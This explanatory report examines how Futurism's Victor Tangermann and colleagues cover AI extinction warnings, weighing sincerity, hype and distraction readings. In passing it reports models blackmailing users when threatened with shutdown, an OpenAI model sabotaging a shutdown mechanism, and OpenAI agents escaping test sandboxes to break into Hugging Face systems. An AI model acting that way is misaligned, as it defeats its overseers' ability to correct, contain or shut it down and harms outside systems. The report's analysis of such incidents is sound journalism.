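# Victor Tangermann, Futurism and the reporting of AI extinction warnings

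## Who Victor Tangermann is and how Futurism reports on AI

Victor Tangermann is a senior editor at Futurism, an American science and technology news site. His subjects include extinction warnings, which are public statements that AI could cause human extinction. The best known is the CAIS statement, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Many AI researchers and executives have also issued their own warnings. Futurism has reported on both the warnings and their critics, who say that they work as advertising or draw attention away from damage AI already does.

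Tangermann writes in his staff profile that he has been at Futurism since 2017, in a role that has grown to include design, writing and "increasingly editing". AI is one of several subjects he covers. He lists space exploration and advanced transportation first among his interests, and further down the effects of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other media) on society, policy and democratic institutions, along with clean energy, physics, biology and the behaviour of tech leaders.

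Alex Klokus and Jordan Lejuwaan founded Futurism in 2017 with a grant from the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism. Singularity University, a company that teaches executives about emerging technology, bought the site in 2019, and Recurrent Ventures, a media company backed by venture capital, took it over in 2021. Futurism's undated *About Us* page lists a small newsroom of one executive editor (Jon Christian), one senior editor (Tangermann), two staff writers and two contributors. The staff write there that they publish "entirely free of editorial interference from our parent company", and that the site earns its money from advertising and some commission on product sales. Their promise of independence covers only the owner. Advertising still rewards the headlines that draw the most readers, and few are stronger than the end of humanity, though this incentive proves nothing about any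 particular article.

### The articles he has signed

In this report, an article counts as Tangermann's only if it carries his byline. Articles by colleagues are credited to them, and articles with no visible author are credited to Futurism. Only three articles on extinction warnings are certainly his by this rule.

- Tangermann's *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (2026), of 9 September 2026, is about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude.
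- Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* is about two leaders of AI safety organisations. It has no printed date, but he calls GPT-5 OpenAI's latest model and draws on a magazine article of August 2025, so he must have written it that month or soon after.
- Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, also undated, is about an opinion piece by Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian.

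That is a short record for someone who has spent nine years at the site, and it is probably incomplete. His colleagues have clearly written a good deal of Futurism's coverage. Of the eight stories on a 2025 version of Futurism's *artificial superintelligence* topic page, Noor Al-Sibai wrote seven and Maggie Harrison Dupré wrote the other. In October 2026, Frank Landymore was writing such stories. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people gradually hand over their thinking and decisions to AI until they have lost control. Two days later, *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026) reported Geoffrey Hinton's view that humankind must get on AI's side or be "toast". Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

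Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a warning of a world "in peril". Readers could easily confuse this Futurism article with Tangermann's, which is also about a frightened researcher leaving Anthropic.

Bylines also do not show which of his colleagues' articles Tangermann edited or who wrote a headline, since at many news sites an editor does that. If a headline and the text beneath it disagree, Futurism is responsible for the disagreement, and readers can safely attribute only the text to Tangermann.

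### How an aggregated article works

All three articles are aggregated news, short pieces in which a writer retells another outlet's reporting and adds context or comment. The method is common and cheap, and it lets a small newsroom cover a story within hours without doing its own interviews. The retirement article is a good one to examine in detail.

It starts from a piece in *The Atlantic*, which a blogger reposted under the title *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025). The magazine's reporter had spoken to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI more capable than people, and to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The reporter described how people who had spent years asking for safeguards were drifting toward fatalism. Soares explained that "we've run out of time" because the industry is moving too fast.

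Tangermann keeps the most striking personal detail from this, which is that Soares has stopped saving for retirement, and quotes his explanation, "I just don't expect the world to be around." He paraphrases Hendrycks, who also expects humanity to be gone by the time he would retire. He credits the magazine by name for both details and for the point that companies have a growing financial motive to give AI systems more control. He leaves out Soares's remark about having run out of time, so the reader learns little about why Soares thinks the situation is lost.

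Tangermann's additions take up more space than the material he keeps. He explains who "AI doomers" are, then lists items that might support them: experts who agreed that AI will sooner or later get hold of nuclear codes, models that blackmailed users when threatened with shutdown, an OpenAI model that sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in work by the safety group Palisade Research, and OpenAI's own warning that advanced models could help skilled people make bioweapons. He gives each about a sentence and says almost nothing about how the researchers set up their tests. Readers can't tell whether the blackmail happened in ordinary use or in a scenario that researchers had designed to provoke it, which matters a good deal for how worried they should be.

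But he then writes that AI in its current form already causes plenty of harm, and names disinformation and "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop around heavy chatbot use. He also points out that GPT-5 had trouble counting the Rs in "strawberry". Near the end of the article, he spends a paragraph on the Trump administration's dislike of regulation.

The headline is much more confident than the article. In the headline, which appears under the mocking label "AI Death Cult", "AI Experts" no longer save because they assume AI "Will Kill Us All by Then". The text refers instead to "some researchers", and Soares is the only one Tangermann names as having stopped saving. Tangermann paraphrases Soares as assuming that AI has "already guaranteed" humanity's end, which is stronger than the quotation that follows, where Soares only expects it. Tangermann himself writes that whether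 the evidence shows a path to extinction "remains to be seen".

The gap is plainer still in the article on Torres. *The Washington Post* had headed the original opinion piece with a question about "one potential side effect of AI". Torres was worried about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In Torres's example, a system told to establish world peace launches every nuclear weapon, because without humans there can be no war. Tangermann reports this as something that could happen, and he notes the "substantial 'if'" over whether anyone will ever build such a system. The picture caption uses the word "possible", but the headline uses "likely", and nothing in the argument as he retells it supports the stronger word.

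Torres has since become a critic of this kind of coverage. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) complains that journalists keep giving a platform to people from what Torres calls the TESCREAL movement, a cluster of futurist ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. Torres's examples include Soares and Coxon, the central figures of Tangermann's other two articles.

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, and Tangermann published his article the next morning, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report and Coxon's posts on X. In the headline, Coxon accuses only "the Company", Anthropic, of threatening humanity's survival, but he made the charge against both Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI, as Tangermann says in the text. The complaint was also more detailed than "threatening the survival of humankind" conveys. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit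 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake.

### The terms, and three ways to frame a warning

AI existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People often switch between this broader meaning and extinction alone. After Coxon's resignation, Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how people can supervise AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a qualification that headlines can easily omit. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes his post.

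"Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe. Tangermann defines it more loosely in the retirement article, as someone who believes that AI will take people's jobs, that rogue machines will dominate humanity and that humanity may eventually die out. Many people expect only the job losses.

Journalists and commentators frame extinction warnings in three main ways:

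- **Sincere concern.** The speakers believe what they say and want to prevent it.
- **The hype reading.** Extinction warnings serve to advertise AI's power or to benefit those who build it. Richard Seymour argues for this in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).
- **The distraction reading.** Extinction warnings draw attention and regulation away from present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and harm to chatbot users. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, puts the case bluntly. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, hold a milder version: they take long-term risks seriously, but think superintelligence gets outsized attention while today's models already need governing.

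These are not rivals in any strict sense. Seymour holds the hype and distraction readings together, and a person could accept all three.

### Sincerity, truth and effect

The framings can coexist because they mostly address different questions: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it is true, and what effect it has once it is public. Evidence on one question is often not evidence on the others, and Coxon's resignation shows how quickly people confuse them.

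The evidence of sincerity is fairly good. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Shares in a leading AI company are valuable, and people seldom give up that much money for a belief they do not hold, though he might still have wanted attention or influence. Soares's missing retirement savings are similar but weaker evidence, since he can start saving again next year.

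None of this shows that AI will kill anyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, defends Coxon's character against attacks but rejects the forecast of extinction by 2030. Marcus accepts that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, can presumably testify to what many people there think. He considers other parts of what Coxon said speculative or outside Coxon's expertise, and says the media "too rarely distinguishes" between such claims and that testimony.

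Marcus's separation is right, though it can be taken too far. If many of the people who build a technology fear it, that is some evidence of danger, at least where they know things that outsiders do not. How strong that evidence is depends on their reasons for the fear. Hinton has put the chance of doom at 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN, in a remark that appears in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

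Coxon's post passed 110 million views within about a day, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that reached lawmakers and investors. The view count doesn't show whether the post had the effects that the hype and distraction readings are about, such as raising or lowering Anthropic's value or crowding other AI problems out of the news. Nor would those effects show whether the warning was sincere or accurate, since a warning could be both and still help a company sell its products, or be mistaken and still lead to a sensible law.

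Tangermann's article on Coxon blurs these distinctions from its opening sentence, where AI researchers are "watching in terror" as their creation takes on "a life of its own". He makes both claims in his own voice, though the first is about researchers' feelings and the second is about machines. He supports the second with a real incident. OpenAI admitted that a group of its models had escaped their constraints during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence about whether the danger exists, but a hurried reader could easily take Coxon's resignation, which mainly shows what Coxon believes, as confirmation of the worst interpretation of the incident.

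In the other two articles he raises the question of whether the warnings are true but does not answer it. He ends the retirement piece by writing that whether society will collapse "almost feels beside the point", given the troubles people already face. In the other article, he writes that whether to heed Torres "feels irrelevant", because regulators will not rein in the big technology companies and everyone will find out soon enough.

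## Warnings treated as sincere concern

Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known warning that reporters took as sincere. On 1 May 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google after about a decade, and he told Cade Metz of *The New York Times* that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI. He was 75 and had worked since 1972 on neural networks, the mathematical systems that learn from data and underlie today's chatbots.

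Some readers took this to mean that he had left to attack Google. He denied it on Twitter the same day, writing that he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported the denial. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for *The Spectator*, he gave Lazarus (2023) three reasons for leaving: he was finding technical work harder at his age; he wanted to praise Google, which would be more credible from outside; and he thought that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself a little, even if nobody asks him to.

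### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than anything he and his colleagues were building. Then PaLM, a Google language model, shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He had expected machines to outthink people in 30 to 50 years or more, but by the week he left Google he tentatively said 5 to 20, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

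Hinton argues that AI is dangerous partly because digital systems can run as thousands of identical copies and can instantly share what any one copy learns, while people pass on knowledge slowly. He expects developers to let such systems set their own sub-goals, because that makes them more efficient. Since more power helps with almost any goal, a system will tend to seek it as a sub-goal. If several such systems compete, the one that makes the most copies of itself will win, and Hinton sees no reason why being nice to humans would help it do so. He could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and the mother is wired to care.

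The first step is fairly secure, but the later ones are more open to dispute. A system could work out that power is useful and still have learned in training not to pursue it, and for now companies largely decide which systems get copied. Metz reported that many of Hinton's students and colleagues called the threat hypothetical.

Hinton's numbers need care too. When Lazarus pressed him for a probability that AI would kill humanity, he borrowed an idea from Pascal, "in a very sloppy way", that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50 per cent. This figure reflects ignorance more than a forecast. With a third alternative, such as AI taking control and leaving people alive, the same rule would give one in three. FOX 5 New York's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025) reported that his later figure of 10 to 20 per cent, in the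 version he gave CBS in 2025, was the risk that AI might take control from humans. Losing control could lead to extinction, but it is a different event. He has kept up the warning since. In June 2026, Lichtenberg's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026) reported that he expected beings much smarter than people soon.

### The regret that grew

Metz paraphrased Hinton as saying that a part of him "now regrets his life's work". The quotation beside it is milder. In it, Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets", and called his decision to work on AI wise at the time, though it might have turned out to be unfortunate. In October 2023 he again said he had no regrets, citing the technology's enormous potential benefits, according to the University of Toronto.

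Futurism ran its own report on the resignation in 2023, but its author is uncertain, so it should not be credited to Tangermann. In the site's later version of the story, *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*, Landymore (2025) writes that Hinton "said he regretted his life's work", leaving out "part of him" and the two denials. The change is small, but regret makes a warning sound like a confession, which readers are more inclined to believe. DW mistakenly reported that Hinton told the *Times* that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase Metz quotes from an open letter Hinton had declined to sign.

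Landymore's tone is weary. He writes that Hinton "never misses an opportunity to issue foreboding proclamations", and he counters Hinton's forecast of mass unemployment by pointing to the many AI agents that had failed embarrassingly at customer support. He doesn't question Hinton's honesty. Another colleague, Wilkins, covered Hinton's views on employment in *The AI Industry Can’t Profit Unless It Replaces Human Jobs*. Tangermann's byline isn't on either article or on Landymore's 2026 report about Hinton and conscious machines, but it is on the September 2026 article about Jacob Coxon.

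### One sentence with many signatures

Hinton signed the CAIS statement four weeks after his departure became public. The statement reads in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement was news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed, as did professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

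The signatories took no position on how AI would kill people, how likely that is, when it might happen or what anyone should do. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could sign alongside someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain. This vagueness probably made the long list of signatories possible. Earlier that month, O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, had reported for the Associated Press that the field's pioneers disagreed about the dangers.

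The press release goes further than the statement. Its headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had compared the risks only as priorities, not by size. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for global cooperation like that on nuclear weapons and also named AI's immediate risks, but the signatories endorsed only the one-sentence statement.

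A signature on a warning is weak evidence of sincerity. Signing takes a minute, a professor risks almost nothing by doing it, and an executive can sign and keep building the technology.

### Yudkowsky's shutdown, as Futurism told it

Earlier that spring, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed a specific remedy in *TIME*. He had refused to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down the big clusters of chips used to train the most powerful models and to cap the computing power anyone may use for training, with no exception for militaries. The cap would fall as training methods grew more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at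 the risk of war.

Futurism reported this in an article with no visible author. Nearly all of its seventeen paragraphs retell his case, many in long quotations, and the retelling is fair. The writer includes his condition that an airstrike would come only if someone broke an international agreement, and his view that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves.

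Futurism reported the proposed airstrikes, but its main omission was the reason for such extreme measures. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, quoted the argument that people normally learn from failed attempts, but a failed first attempt with superhuman intelligence would leave nobody alive to learn. If so, a short pause followed by the usual trial and error would not be enough. But most of the case for airstrikes no longer holds if weaker systems fail first in ways that people survive and can study.

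The writer passes judgement only a few times. Midway through, he says Yudkowsky "has the receipts", meaning a survey in which many experts were deeply concerned about existential risk. The survey shows that others share Yudkowsky's concern, but it doesn't show that everyone will die. Near the end, the writer mocks Yudkowsky's fear for his young daughter as "but what about the children" posturing. But the last paragraph suggests that Yudkowsky may be worth listening to because he has dedicated his life to the subject. This is an appeal to his sincerity, and the writer never says whether his argument is good.

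### Coxon and Hubinger

In his resignation post of 8 September 2026, Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Axios reported that he also said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrasing for the press but tell him privately that they are afraid. If so, the public warnings understate what insiders think, but the claim rests on his account of private conversations, and he named nobody.

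Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly supported him within hours. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. According to Fortune (2026), he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. But he also said the company was "trying its best", a reassurance that Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included.

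The two men made different claims. Coxon gave a date about four years away but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability over ten years. Hubinger did clearly confirm that people at Anthropic hold the belief. Coxon also went further than the CAIS signatories when he wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous. In response, Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* cited greenhouse gas emissions and a war that the country with the largest nuclear arsenal was then fighting.

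### The argument from personal cost

The case for believing that such people mean what they say runs roughly as follows:

1. The speaker gives up something valuable in order to give the warning.
2. The speaker held the view before it brought money or attention.
3. The speaker accepts hostile scrutiny.
4. People who do these things are seldom lying about what they believe.
5. So the speaker probably believes the warning.

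The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Someone who only pretends to be afraid has little reason to accept a loss unless they gain more from the pretence, so the first two premises matter only if the loss is real and the person didn't expect a larger reward.

Hinton does moderately well. He gave up a post at Google, but it was part-time, he was at an age when he was finding the work difficult, and years earlier Google had paid $44 million for the company he started with two students. He fails the second premise as it stands, because he told Lazarus he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence until recently. But his late change of mind also counts in his favour, because it cast doubt on the value of his life's work, and few people look for reasons to do that. He has also taken hard questions for three years, and he admitted at the outset that he had no solution.

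The second premise is by far the strongest in Yudkowsky's case. He had been warning about AI for 20 years, mostly to small audiences, when DT Next's *DoomsdAI* profiled him. At their first meeting, he told the reporter that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill him. He told TIME that when he went on a cryptocurrency podcast in February 2023, he expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" and was surprised that people listened. It is harder to see what he has given up, because his career and his institute both depend on the warning. The institute says it doesn't match its employees' pension contributions because AI will make ordinary retirement planning moot, but this policy also saves it money. He also invited intense scrutiny by proposing airstrikes in a national magazine.

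Coxon has the best claim on the first premise. He left before his shares vested, whereas Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had waited until after theirs did. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which could have made him very rich. His record on the second premise is thin, because at both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and so helped build what he now fears. That doesn't make him a liar, since people do change their minds on the job, but he can't point to two decades of unrewarded warnings as Yudkowsky can. He was open to scrutiny and gave interviews at once, though critics still had little to examine.

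Futurism has not treated every such resignation alike. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, Landymore wondered what his "angle" was and dwelt on his plan to study poetry and a footnote citing a book co-written by a disgraced spiritual guru. These details have little bearing on whether Sharma believed his own warning.

### Sincere, and possibly wrong

So the argument succeeds fairly well for all three men, though on different premises. But it is only about whether they believe their warnings, and sincere people are often mistaken. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a hostile reply to Coxon and Hubinger, the writer Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, in which an AI rapidly builds better versions of itself.

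Hinton also shows that sincere people can be wrong. He says he was wrong about brains and machines for 49 years, and if he wasn't, he is wrong now. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, rejects his conclusion just as earnestly. Agreement inside Anthropic is also weaker evidence than the number of worried employees might suggest, because the company has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, which tends to attract people who were already worried.

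A different complaint is that a warning can be sincere but too vague to act on. In the *Fortune* article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) gives Coxon credit for forgoing his shares but objects that his post is vague and offers no proof. He named no project to stop, no law to pass and no leader who should step down. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck whom she quotes, says Coxon revealed nothing that wasn't already public and so was not blowing the whistle on either company. Another journalist, Taylor Lorenz, predicts that fear without specifics will produce "terrible policy".

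Forlini's complaint is fair, though it doesn't bear on whether Coxon was honest or right. A departing employee who published internal messages might well face a lawsuit, but Coxon could have proposed a law without revealing any secrets. Yudkowsky, an outsider, had set out a whole programme in 2023, though an alarming one. Forlini also thinks the lack of detail may have one benefit, since other researchers may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects them to bring proof. Coxon's main appeal was to those researchers. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". But he took the message to the general press on the day he posted it, and when a friend who covers arts and culture asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse, Forlini found no answer in anything he had written.

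## Warnings treated as hype or self-interest

Sam Altman signed the same one-sentence statement as Hinton, but unlike Hinton, he had not left his job. He ran OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and some journalists asked what he stood to gain by signing.

Futurism covered the signing in an article with no visible author. The Greek news site Protothema reprinted it on 1 June 2023 as *OpenAI CEO signs letter warning AI could cause Human “Extinction”* (2023) and credited only its own newsroom, so there is no basis for naming Tangermann or any of his colleagues as the writer.

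### Futurism on Altman's signature

The writer finds Altman's signature funny ("Yes, we're LOLing") because he is probably doing more than anyone else to create advanced AI, and says many other signatories are also trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The writer still calls it "definitely a good thing" that the head of the best-known AI company is concerned. The writer notes that Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to counter "bad" AI, but that it later began pursuing profit. Since ChatGPT appeared, according to the writer, Altman has said AI frightens him while bragging about how much better it will make the world. The writer concludes that Altman is "looking out for his bottom line", and that if saying the right things about risk raises OpenAI's profile, "so be it".

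The contradiction is real but smaller than the jokes suggest. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone, that somebody will build it regardless, and that a careful company should build it first. The writer describes OpenAI's founding purpose in similar terms. This reasoning is suspiciously convenient for people who want to build AI, and it may be wrong, but people can sincerely believe it.

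The ending doesn't follow from the rest, because the writer offers no message, investor pitch or colleague's account to show that Altman signed for commercial reasons. The writer also mocks him as a "doomsday prepper", someone who prepares for the collapse of society. That is some evidence that his fear is sincere, since people seldom prepare for catastrophes they don't fear, though he may have something other than AI in mind.

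Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, had already made a better case for suspicion. Altman had criticised the earlier letter calling for a six-month pause because it lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. The CAIS statement had even less nuance, but it didn't call for a pause. Meyer thought this was a big part of its appeal to company leaders, since it talked up the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. His explanation accounts for both of Altman's choices, whether Altman was being cynical or was worried about AI and thought a pause was the wrong remedy.

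### The hype argument

The general argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who says a product could end humanity is advertising how powerful it is.
2. The speaker profits from that impression, or from regulation that burdens rivals.
3. So the warning is marketing.

Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, defends the first step well in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share sales and have to persuade people that the technology is worth the money. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. Coxon's posts show how easily a warning can also serve as a pitch. In a passage that Tangermann quoted, Coxon predicted systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", and much of that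 could appear in a prospectus if taken out of context.

But it isn't obvious that fear sells. Serazio himself studied more than seventy recent commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The advertisers promoted AI for organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled that the public has taken their warnings at face value. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

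Warnings of doom may put off the public but attract investors. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks the warnings are aimed at investors. So does Richard Seymour in Jacobin, who thinks insiders who warn of extinction really mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented funding. This is plausible for a vague statement about powerful technology, but it fits Hubinger's post poorly, because Hubinger told anyone thinking of buying Anthropic's shares that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

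The second step fails for many of the people who signed the CAIS statement, though press coverage partly hid this. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* described the signatories as more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI, and Popular Science ran the headline *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. But the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, is a nonprofit, and its press release also listed philosophers, legal scholars, economists and physicists. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, had no chatbot to promote. Bill McKibben, an environmentalist, even had a reason not to sign, since a new global emergency could take attention away from climate change. He told Meyer that after watching the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he hoped it might deal with one of these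 problems in time.

Some people also gave the warning before there was much AI to sell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky began warning of the danger earlier.

A speaker may want something other than money. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that young people who resign from AI companies know they will attract attention, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous and important. He added that they claim to give up money when they already have their stock options. This doesn't match Coxon's account that his Anthropic equity had not vested when he left. A desire for attention is harder to rule out, but that motive could be attributed to nearly anyone who speaks in public, including Jordan.

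### Do the companies want to be regulated?

None of these replies helps Altman, who has a company to promote and might also gain from regulation. If a government required a licence to train large models, OpenAI could pay for the lawyers and safety tests more easily than a start-up could. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus argued for a national or international agency to govern AI, and TerraDaily reported that Altman, who was also there, backed the idea.

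The suspicion is reasonable, but the hearing is weak evidence for it. Marcus wanted an agency because he did not trust the big companies, and he warned against leaving power to them. Altman supported an agency too, so support alone can't show that a person wants to hold back competitors. One would have to look at which companies the rules would cover, what compliance would cost, and who would write the tests.

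The CAIS statement is even weaker evidence, because it proposed no rules. Meyer complained that it left AI leaders free to do as they liked, which is nearly the opposite of objecting that they wanted regulation. A company could want both a say over future rules and no limits in the meantime, but a critic would need more evidence of that than a one-sentence statement that mentions AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

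The conclusion is too strong even for a speaker who meets both premises. Serazio doesn't draw it; he thinks a warning can be both alarm and advertising, and that it helps sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to. A financial interest is a reason to rely less on the speaker's word alone, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, makes his money from the AI boom and says there is no chance of the world ending by 2030. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, Altman's warning and Huang's reassurance would both be false.

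### LeCun: sincere but mistaken

Critics often merge the charges that the warnings are insincere, that they are wrong and that they help the industry. Futurism's article on Altman comes closest to an accusation of insincerity, although its writer accepts that Altman is concerned. LeCun mainly thinks the people giving the warnings are wrong.

In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and said that followers of effective altruism inside AI labs suffer from "paranoia". Effective altruism is a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and Amodei denies belonging to it. These insults are not accusations of lying, since a deluded person believes the delusion. LeCun does suspect salesmanship in predictions of mass unemployment. In May 2026 he said of those predictions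 that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Angelo 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*).

Yann LeCun's reasons for dismissing the warnings have shifted a little. In 2024, according to TechSpot, he said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and were not as smart as a house cat. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI taking over the world was science fiction. He said that today's systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear, and that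 developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet.

The exceptions are a large concession, because AI systems are made of software and attack software when they break into other computers. Someone worried about self-improving AI would probably have chosen the same two fields to watch. His point about gradual progress is stronger because it addresses the fear that the first dangerous system will arrive without warning, but gradual progress helps only if people respond to the early failures.

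LeCun told Forlini that in one such failure, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball cites, similarly says that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. This explanation answers the fear that a machine woke up and rebelled, but it is less reassuring as a reply to Coxon, who complained that the companies are careless with something dangerous.

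LeCun has a commercial interest as well. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, notes that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" for industry, a rival approach to the language models he criticises.

### Marcus: sincere but useful to the industry

Marcus also thinks the forecast of extinction is wrong. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine, even one that wanted power, would kill every human. His more unusual charge is that a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists respond to each new warning by investing billions more.

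In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues at length that doomers wanted to slow AI down and sped it up instead. By insisting that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) was close, he says, they gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggests that this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, was so aggressive when Amodei resisted letting the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control. Altman then signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes.

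Marcus's argument is harder to answer than the hype argument because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, but it is also harder to prove. He would have to show that investors would have spent much less if nobody had warned them, and he offers only a sequence of events, with no comparison. Coincidences are easy to find. For example, Nvidia reached a value of a trillion dollars on the day the CAIS statement came out, as Meyer mentioned later in the same newsletter, but it had also just unveiled new AI products.

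A simpler explanation for much of the investment is that the products got better, which gave investors a reason to pay for them without warnings of extinction. In a 2025 draft that he quotes in the essay, Marcus saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists "except in menial work, like autocomplete for coding". By October 2026, even LeCun was making an exception for mathematics and software.

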